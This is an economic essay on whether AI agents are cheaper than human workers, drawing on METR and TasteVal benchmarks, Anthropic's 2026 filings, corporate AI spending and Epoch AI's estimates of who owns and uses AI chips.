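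A second bias is harder to correct. Some tasks suit AI better than others of the same length, and a model succeeds most often at those, so the costs of its successes come mostly from tasks that are easier for it. Woodruff partly checked for this at the 80% horizon, where models complete most of the tasks, and the ratios were still well below 1.

METR's human times have a similar bias. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that they are averages over only the people who finished each task. An employer also pays for the hours of people who fail. Counting those failures lengthened the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, and would also raise the cost of human work in a comparison. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

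### Failed attempts and human checking

Someone usually has to check the work, and this can cost more than the AI does. Suppose a task takes a person two hours and costs $240. An AI attempt costs 3% of that, or $7.20, and succeeds half the time. A person spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt, which costs $30, and always recognises a failure. If every retry has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before, the expected cost is:

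(cost of an attempt + cost of review) ÷ chance of success = ($7.20 + $30) ÷ 0.5 = $74.40

The $74.40 total is 31% of the human cost, about ten times the ratio for a single attempt, and $60 of it pays for human review. Making the AI ten times cheaper would save only about $13. A free automatic test that caught every failure would save $30, because the reviewer would then check only the successful attempt. Without such a test, the AI is cheaper than the person if it succeeds more than 15.5% of the time.

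Automatic tests are seldom that good. METR reported in March 2026 that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, would not be accepted into the software they were written for. People may also need to step in while the AI is working. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI-run research project that needed one to two hours of human oversight a day when it was active, and does not claim that the project was cheaper than a researcher.

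Retries may also be less useful than the formula implies. A 50% success rate could mean that the model has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others. In the second case, retrying a failed task achieves nothing. The employer would do best to pay for one attempt and one review, then give the failures to a person, at an expected cost of $37.20 + (0.5 × $240) = $157.20. That is still cheaper than giving every task to a person, but more than twice the cost with independent retries.

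One long attempt is sometimes better than several shorter ones for the same money. *Infrathon* (2026), a test of agents that make AI software run faster, compared one long run with the best of several shorter runs that together used the same GPU time. The long run did better in nine of twelve comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better with it on three of the six.

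### List prices and the price of a task

The cost of an attempt is hard to predict from a price list. Developers charge by the token, and some models use far more tokens than others because they reason at greater length. A model priced at $2 per million tokens that uses five million costs $10 for the task, while one priced at $5 per million that uses one million costs $5.

A Stanford-led team, Lingjiao Chen, Chi Zhang and colleagues, compared the list prices of reasoning models with what they cost on real workloads in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026). *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that the model with the lower list price cost more to use in about one in three of 336 comparisons. On questions answered in a single step, this was because the models differed in how much they reasoned. Agents also differed in how many steps they took and how much earlier text they reread at each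 step.

The study ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality, so a model that cost less may also have done worse work. A measure called Cost-of-Pass accounts for both by combining the cost of inference with the success rate. The worked example does the same but also includes human review.

This makes a cost ratio calculated from token counts more reliable for METR's data than one calculated from list prices alone. Woodruff had the token counts but not the split between text the models read and text they wrote, which developers charge for at different rates. Woodruff therefore averaged the two prices and found the result reasonably accurate on a few tasks for which METR had recorded the exact cost.

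### The cost of improving a training program

Ordinary software tasks have an end point, but a researcher can nearly always spend more in search of a better result. In July, METR (2026) therefore proposed a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to be better value than people below this budget and worse value above it.

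METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 successive records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave estimates of about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

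Six AI models then worked alone from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for inference and experiments. Many of their apparent improvements were statistical noise. When METR retested the results, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no improvement. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster.

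These results depend heavily on the estimate of human effort, which is uncertain. METR recalculated the expenditure horizons of the two strongest models for three different human costs:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks its figure of $2,500 for the human cost is probably too low, and a higher figure would make the agents look better. The figure leaves out the research papers that inspired some of the records, as well as time spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year.

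However, the contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of the agents' changes, which accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Most of the changes were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer considered less useful for training other models.

METR's agents spent 70% to 90% of their money on experiments. They had constant access to 32 H100s and probably used them wastefully, though METR doubts that a more economical setup would have produced much larger improvements. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. METR left this spending out of the human cost because it was so small.

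### Newer agents against expert researchers

METR's test soon no longer covered the best models. It did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. In October 2026, the result of a test with newer models was much more favourable to AI.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. It used eight new AI research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model being tested proposed experiments, and a separate AI coding agent ran them on one H100, using at most 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and the paper compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem.

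Opus 5.5 could reach the same score as the best expert with less than half the chip time (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Its average run cost $282, including the coding agent and the H100, while an expert's run cost $9,123 on the same basis, with pay at $119 an hour. The agent's cost was about 3% of the expert's, which happens to match Woodruff's figure for software tasks.

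If anything, this understates the advantage on these problems. Each problem had three experts on average, so getting the best human attempt cost about $27,000, while the result for Opus 5.5 is an average over all its runs. Jaffe and Sherburn also found savings they had not used. In an early trial, a small change to how the system reused text it had already processed cut the research model's fees about fivefold with no effect on its measured performance.

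With agents this cheap, a laboratory could also pay for more reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, reason more while its experiments ran. This raised the total cost by 53% and made the model about 1.38 times as efficient with its chip time, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

Several things may explain why agents did so much better here than on NanoGPT. The models were newer, and nobody had worked on the problems before, while METR's agents started from a program that had already gone through 78 records, including some improvements by AI agents. TasteVal also gave the agents a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0 fell from slightly better than the experts to about half as efficient as them, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.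 The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had a score to work with.

A lack of original ideas does not seem to explain the difference. Neither the experts' solutions nor any of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature.

The test did not include judging which problems are worth solving, and models seem to be weaker at that kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR to use. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If no attempt succeeds, there is no cost per success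 to compare with a person's.

### When experiments cost more than researchers

The 3% ratio in TasteVal also depends on the experiments being small. Forty hours on an H100 cost $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn used, so nearly all of the $9,123 for an expert was pay, the part an agent replaces. Excluding chip time, the agent cost about $180 and the expert about $9,000.

Suppose the same problem needed $10,000 of experiments, whether the agent or the expert worked on it. The project would then cost $10,180 with the agent and $19,000 with the expert, a ratio of 0.54. With $100,000 of experiments, the totals would be $100,180 and $109,000, a ratio of 0.92. The laboratory would save only 8% by using the agent, even though the agent itself would cost the same as before.

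In research on that scale, choosing experiments well matters more than cheap labour. If Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage carried over, the model would need only about $43,000 of experiments to match the expert's results from $100,000. We don't know whether it would, because TasteVal ran one experiment at a time on a single chip, whereas frontier developers run many large ones in parallel.

More computing power does little for an agent that makes poor choices. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each trained a model with up to 1,000 GPU-hours, and the amount an agent used had almost no relation to how much its model improved on benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 each. Renting 1,000 GPU-hours at roughly $3 an hour would cost about $3,000, about ten times the $288 that GPT-6 Astra spent on model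 fees. A small group could afford either sum, but not experiments thousands of times larger.

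## Company accounts of spending on computing and staff

Company accounts cover research on a scale that no outside test can reproduce, and they allow spending on computing to be compared with spending on staff. Anthropic now spends several times as much on computing as on staff. Most of that computing doesn't do work that an employee would otherwise do, so the difference doesn't show that AI has become more expensive than human workers.

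### Anthropic's compute and personnel expense

Anthropic had to publish its finances to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, covered the first half of the year, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim accounts are unaudited.

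Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). They cost another $9.863 billion in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of $18.808 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the third-quarter cost was 58% of that quarter's revenue.

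Anthropic spent far less on its staff. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a news item from the Chinese outlet DoNews, gives personnel expense of $4.8 billion over the nine months and $1.7 billion in the third quarter, for 5,300 employees. Subtracting the third quarter leaves about $3.1 billion for the first half.

| Period in 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Personnel | Compute ÷ personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
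| January to June | $8.945 billion | $3.1 billion | 2.9 |
| July to September | $9.863 billion | $1.7 billion | 5.8 |
| January to September | $18.808 billion | $4.8 billion | 3.9 |

Anthropic's spending on computing covers serving customers, training runs, experiments and the work that Claude, its AI model, does for the company's own staff. Only Claude's work for staff is a plausible substitute for employees. Sacra warns that the spending figure is too broad even for calculating Anthropic's profit on serving customers.

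The ratio doubled in the third quarter partly because Anthropic paid more for some of its computing. It bought $5.0 billion of computing, about half the quarter's total, under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was twice the long-term price, the same computing would have cost $2.5 billion less at long-term prices, and the ratio would have been 4.3. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes most of the fall in the company's adjusted profit margin, from 19% to 15%, to this more expensive computing.

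The personnel figure also depends on what counts as pay. Of the $1.7 billion, $1.1 billion was the accounting cost of shares given to employees, so salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes came to about $0.6 billion. Anthropic also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which must appear elsewhere in the accounts because it is larger than the whole personnel line. Counting it as a staff cost would lower the third-quarter ratio to 2.7.

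Anthropic's employees are unusually expensive. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts their average cost at $107,000 a month, including shares. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is about $640 an hour, or roughly $225 without the shares. The tests of AI agents mostly assumed that human labour costs about $120 an hour. An AI system that is only slightly cheaper than a person in those tests could therefore be much cheaper than an Anthropic employee, if the employee takes as long as that person over the task.

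### The value of Claude's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed that the value of its internal Claude use, measured at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*). In April, the monthly value exceeded the company's monthly personnel expense, excluding stock compensation, for the first time.

To value its use at list prices, a company multiplies the tokens its staff and agents use by what a customer would pay for them. Anthropic's current prices per million tokens are:

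| Model | Text the model reads | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |

Because the prices are fixed, growth in the total comes mostly from more use. Switching from Opus to Fable can also raise it, since the same number of tokens costs two and a half times as much on Fable.

The April milestone was easier to reach because it left out stock compensation. In the third quarter, personnel expense was nearly three times as large with stock compensation as without it. If the ratio was similar in the spring and internal use was doubling every month, the value of Claude's work would have passed full personnel expense about six weeks after the April milestone.

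List value is also well above cost. As Neely notes, Anthropic doesn't pay itself retail prices, and its accounts give a rough lower limit for the markup. Third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times all compute and infrastructure expense. Only part of that expense went on serving customers, so on average they paid more than 1.72 times the cost of the computing they used. If that part was half, similar to the split at OpenAI in 2025, they paid about 3.4 times the cost. The markup at list prices is higher still, because some customers get discounts.

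Internal use of Claude probably costs Anthropic more than the average cost of computing suggests. When computing is scarce, the company can't sell the hours that Claude spends on Anthropic's own software. Anthropic could buy more capacity, but in the third quarter it was paying extra for capacity at short notice. Internal use costs less than list value, however, whenever chips would otherwise sit idle.

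A hedge fund estimates the actual cost at about $420 million a month, or 13% of Anthropic's compute cost (Seyfferth, 2026, *Hedgefonds schätzt, dass Anthropic monatlich 420 Mio. Dollar an Rechenkosten*). The dollar figure and the percentage are a single estimate, because Anthropic's third-quarter compute expense averaged $3.29 billion a month and 13% of that is $427 million. Anthropic has disclosed only the list value.

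The disclosures are also consistent with a much higher cost:

- Growth of 250 times in eight months is close to a doubling every month. At a steady rate, the five months from April to September would have multiplied internal use by 32.
- Personnel expense without shares averaged about $200 million a month in the third quarter. With a smaller staff in April, it might have been $150 million.
- Multiplying $150 million by 32 gives a list value of $4.8 billion in September.
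- Dividing by a markup of 3.4 gives a cost of about $1.4 billion, more than 40% of the month's compute expense.

If most of the growth came before April, or if the markup is larger, the cost would be closer to the hedge fund's figure. So the true cost could easily be three times the estimate.

A developer can run machine researchers for less than an outside laboratory can, because it pays only the cost of the computing while the laboratory pays the customer's price for the same model. At an average customer price of 3.4 times cost, internal use that costs Anthropic $420 million a month would cost an outsider about $1.4 billion. This is a considerable advantage for a company whose core business plan is recursive self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) interprets it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

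### From the total bill to the cost of an hour

By the hedge fund's estimate, Anthropic spends about twice as much on Claude's internal work as on employees' pay, excluding shares. Whether Claude is expensive labour depends on how much work it does for that money.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. With 5,300 employees working 167 hours a month each, this allows a rough hourly cost:

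- employee hours: 5,300 × 167 = about 885,000 a month
- agent hours: 885,000 × 6 = about 5.3 million a month
- cost per agent-hour: $420 million ÷ 5.3 million = about $79

An agent-hour therefore costs about 12% of the full cost of an employee's hour, or 35% of the cost without shares. If internal use costs $1.4 billion a month, an agent-hour costs about $264, which is 41% of the full cost and slightly more than the cost without shares.

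This calculation assumes that all the spending goes to interactive agents. If Anthropic also runs many agents in the background, the cost per hour is lower. Both results are well above the $22.50 per agent-hour in Anthropic's AI safety experiment, perhaps because the staff use more expensive models or run several model calls at once.

An agent-hour that costs $79 breaks even if it replaces a little over seven minutes of an average employee's time. At $264, it has to replace about 25 minutes.

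Employees can't use everything their agents produce. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all of their agents' output. They conclude that human attention now limits what agents can achieve. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The study also found that output per person rose as employees took up AI tools, with engineers producing more code and each sales representative selling more, so at least part of the agents' work is useful. The study doesn't give the cost of the extra output.

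In an internal study at Anthropic, 27% of the work that employees did with AI would not have been done without it, according to *Anthropic Employees Use Claude for 60% of Work, Report 50% Productivity Gain* (2026). Using AI for that work saved no wages, so the computing cost should be compared with the value of the results, which may be well below what a person would have charged.

About 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, according to Sacra. Those tokens would cost between $840 and $4,200 at Opus 5.5's list prices, depending on how many the agents read and how many they wrote. Paying 950 people $120 an hour for the same 21 hours would cost about $2.4 million. Anthropic did not save that much, because nobody would have hired 950 people for this search, but the search added a few thousand dollars to the value of its internal use.

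### OpenAI's spending

OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a compute-to-salary ratio of 1.4. This is a better comparison than Anthropic's totals because research compute excludes the computing used to serve customers. It is still imperfect because the salaries include those of people who do no research.

Salaries also normally exclude shares. At Anthropic, shares made up about 65% of personnel expense in the third quarter of 2026. If the proportion at OpenAI in 2024 was similar, its total staff cost was about $2 billion, twice what it spent on research computing. Whether OpenAI spent more on research computing or on staff therefore depends on whether shares are counted.

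Neither figure measures the cost of research done by AI, because in 2024 people still designed most experiments and used the research compute mainly to test their ideas. Computing and staff were complements, since an additional researcher needed more chips to be productive.

Only broader figures are available for 2025. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Those payments are only a rough guide to OpenAI's spending on computing, because it also buys from other suppliers and Microsoft has been entitled to a share of its revenue. The totals don't separate pay from other costs in the remainder.

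### Nvidia, Uber and Meta

Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, has said that his team spends far more on compute than on employees. This is plausible for a group that trains AI models. Renting 100 H100s for a month costs about $215,000 at the November 2026 price of $2.95 an hour per chip, twice the monthly cost of an average Anthropic employee. The chips run experiments that the researchers could not do by hand, so his remark is evidence about the cost of AI research but little evidence about replacing the researchers.

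The gap at Nvidia also depends on how much the company charges its own teams for chips. Given Nvidia's 75% margin, a team charged the market price would appear to spend about four times as much on chips as one charged the production cost. Nvidia also benefits commercially if other employers start to see large computing budgets as normal.

Uber's spending is closer to a test of AI as labour, because its employees use coding agents for ordinary software work. The company used up its annual budget for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in four months, according to SemiAnalysis, and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with more available on request.

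Uber's budget ran out after four months, so the company spent three times as fast as it had planned. The agents may have been poor value, or employees may have found many more uses for them than the budget allowed. The $1,500 limit is modest next to an engineer's pay. At $120 an hour, it would buy 12.5 hours of work, about 7.5% of a working month, so an employee who reaches the limit and saves two days of work has more than covered the cost.

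The $1,500 could buy much more work than that. At the 3% cost ratio in METR's data, it would pay for tasks that take people more than 400 hours, before allowing for failed attempts and checking. Uber might still be right to set a limit, because it may not have 400 hours of worthwhile extra tasks for every engineer.

A company's token count and computing bill can grow a great deal without any more work getting done. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and competed for places on an internal ranking, and that some had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. One person used about 280 billion. At $2 per million, Sonnet 5.5's current list price for text it reads, that person's use would cost $560,000 and the company's $120 million. Meta probably paid less, because developers charge lower rates for text that an agent rereads.

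### Customers' resistance to their bills

Many business customers began to object to the cost of AI in 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described this resistance as a potential problem for every AI developer. Later, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that two of Anthropic's largest corporate customers were trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude. Both companies have their own AI products, so they may be switching to other AI systems rather than returning to human labour.

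Changes in billing explain part of the shock. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Anthropic Changes Pricing to Bill Firms Based on AI Use* that Anthropic began charging business customers according to how much AI they use, which significantly raised bills for companies with many heavy users. Under a fixed fee, an extra task costs the customer nothing, so employees have little reason to limit their use. A charge for each token makes the cost of that use visible, even if the cost of supplying it hasn't changed.

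Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still grew by 47%. Customers as a group were therefore buying much more AI at lower prices. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who then runs twice as many tasks pays 20% more in total, so a finance department looking only at the bill would conclude that AI had become more expensive.

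### Heavy and light users

Most employees with access to AI cost their companies very little in tokens. According to Rijo, non-coding users of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations, cost an average of less than $75 a month. A few heavy users usually raise such an average, so the typical user probably costs less. Uber's limit is twenty times the $75 figure. The hedge fund estimates that Anthropic's own use comes to about $79,000 per employee a month, more than a thousand times the average for non-coding users.

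The gap between Anthropic and Uber is partly due to different uses of computing. Anthropic's figure may include agents that run research projects with little human involvement, while Uber's limit applies to employees using coding tools. Anthropic also pays only the cost of computing, so the gap would be wider if both companies paid list prices.

Anthropic's sales are similarly concentrated. Just over 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, providing $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, according to Sacra. They spent about $2.2 million each on average, while some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, averaging about $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

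These totals per customer do not translate directly into spending per employee. A large customer may have hundreds of thousands of staff, or it may be a software company that resells Claude's work inside its own product. Such a company's computing bill rises with its sales and has little to do with replacing its own workers.

Card payments show some of what smaller businesses spend on AI. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, describes the AI Index from Ramp, a corporate credit card provider, which uses billing data from 70,000 companies. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of the spending on Anthropic's models in Ramp's data, and the more expensive Fable 5 accounted for 8.0%. Fable's share of the work was probably smaller than its share of spending, since each token cost more. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses,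 and a large company that buys AI through a cloud contract may not show up in card payments.

### What companies would have to disclose

To compare the cost of machine and human work, a company would need to report how much usable work its agents did. The calculation for a month would be:

cost ratio = (cost of internal inference + cost of human review) ÷ (accepted work in human hours × full labour cost per hour)

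Accepted work here means the time people would have needed to produce the results the company used. Inference spending includes failed attempts and should be reported at the company's own cost, with a separate figure at list prices to show outsiders what they would pay.

Suppose that Anthropic's internal inference costs $420 million a month and its employees spend a quarter of their time reviewing the output. A quarter of monthly personnel expense is about $142 million, which brings the total to $562 million. At $640 per human hour, the agents break even if their accepted work would have taken people about 880,000 hours, almost exactly what the whole staff works in a month. That requires one human hour of accepted work for every six agent-hours. If inference costs $1.4 billion instead, the agents need to produce about 2.4 million human hours of accepted work, or one for every 2.2 agent-hours.

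Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing the cost of its internal inference and an estimate of how much work it accepted, ideally based on timing people on a sample of the same tasks. Without those timings, the company could overstate the savings by counting long tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

The cost of computing for experiments should be listed separately from the cost of running the agents. The exception is when an agent needs more experiments than a person to reach the same result, because the extra experiments are then a cost of using the agent. Anthropic's account combines both costs in one compute total, so readers can't tell whether the agents themselves are expensive or only their experiments are.

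## Counts of AI chips and of who owns, rents and uses them

Company accounts show what a few large buyers spend on computing, but not how many AI chips exist or how many another group could rent. No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so all figures are estimates. The most detailed come from Epoch AI.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is a public database that divides the world's AI chips among the companies that bought them. Epoch first estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from its revenue and the average price of a chip, and then assigns those chips to owners. It assigns Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them, and Huawei's chips to China as a whole.

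Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because the company has many customers and doesn't publish what each one buys. It does tell investors roughly what share of its data centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half, and Epoch AI divides that share among them using analysts' estimates. For instance, analysts put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centre products made up 88% of that revenue, and Microsoft presumably bought little else from Nvidia, so its share of data centre revenue was 19% ÷ 0.88, or a little over 21%.

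The largest customers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount of d, they receive more chips per dollar than the average buyer, by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is one half and the discount is 10%, this ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, so a hyperscaler gets about 6% more chips than one would estimate from its spending alone.

Epoch AI checked the result against capital spending. Analysts had attributed about 11% of Nvidia's data centre sales to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised the estimate to about 13%.

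There is better evidence for CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), which publishes the electrical capacity of its data centres. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. In 2025 it disclosed only the megawatts, which Epoch AI converted into chips using similar watts-per-GPU figures for each chip model. The estimate for the end of 2025 is about 520,000 GPUs.

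Some of the other inputs are old or based on little evidence. The analysts' estimates date from 2024 and early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The figure for Oracle's purchases in 2024 comes from a single estimate by one firm. About a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't break down, perhaps mostly smaller neoclouds.

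Past corrections show roughly how large the errors can be. In March 2026 Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed its own numbers. In April Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips, which had inflated the world total by about 5%.

The H100-equivalent is also an approximate unit. Epoch AI calculates it by comparing a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100, but a chip's memory and its connections to other chips also affect how much work it can do, especially when it is running a finished model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counts in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how fast the potential workforce of AI agents is growing.

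### The largest owners

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the computing power in Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The figures are therefore approximate, but both sets show ownership becoming somewhat more concentrated.

Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these came from its own TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million and CoreWeave about 850,000. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, owned about 550,000 and was unusual among AI developers in owning most of the chips it used.

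Epoch AI's ownership shares stop at the end of 2025, because the next quarter's figures were not final when it did the analysis. The stock has changed a lot since then. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in 2026 would supply about one and a half times as much computing power as all the chips sold in earlier years combined.

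The evidence for 2026 doesn't show whether ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter. That is more than half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. But Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of TPUs in 2026, so Google may not own all the new ones.

In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's revenue grew faster from other customers than from hyperscalers. National projects outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", provided 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025. Governments promote these projects, but companies own many of them. Epoch AI thinks they overlap little with the hyperscalers' own sites.

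### The United States and China

Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate which countries the chips end up in. Shipments are easier to trace because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the manufacturing stage that mounts the finished silicon with its memory. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

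The American lead is growing. The United States received 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news item *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are slower on average, partly because of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

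Epoch AI's ownership data give China a smaller share, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The data exclude chips smuggled into China, which a separate estimate puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 8%, fairly close to the customs figure.

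Chinese developers can also rent computing abroad, which current US export controls generally allow, subject to some restrictions. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates don't include this rented computing. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American-owned infrastructure also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. A Chinese open-weight model can reach customers worldwide on hardware that counts as American.

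### Owners and users

Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud companies that own them, so its ownership counts are a poor guide to who is doing AI research. For example, SpaceX owns Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that xAI built to train its own models, but Anthropic has rented the whole site since May 2026.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the range comes from uncertainty about how long new chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The three developers had about 3.5 million, which is 22% of the larger figure and 30% of the smaller.

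The five developers with the most capable AI systems, including Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the frontier divisions of Google and Meta, probably use less than half of the world's AI chips. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements and posts for their users. Other chips run open-weight models, serve smaller developers or do work in biology, robotics and image generation. A group outside the top five could therefore, in principle, assemble a large amount of computing from the rest.

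In September 2026, Epoch AI published more careful estimates for each of the five developers. The table also includes 2024 figures from the accompanying documentation. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
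| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The estimate of OpenAI's chips is among the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the power draw of the models Nvidia was selling at the time. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, almost the same result.

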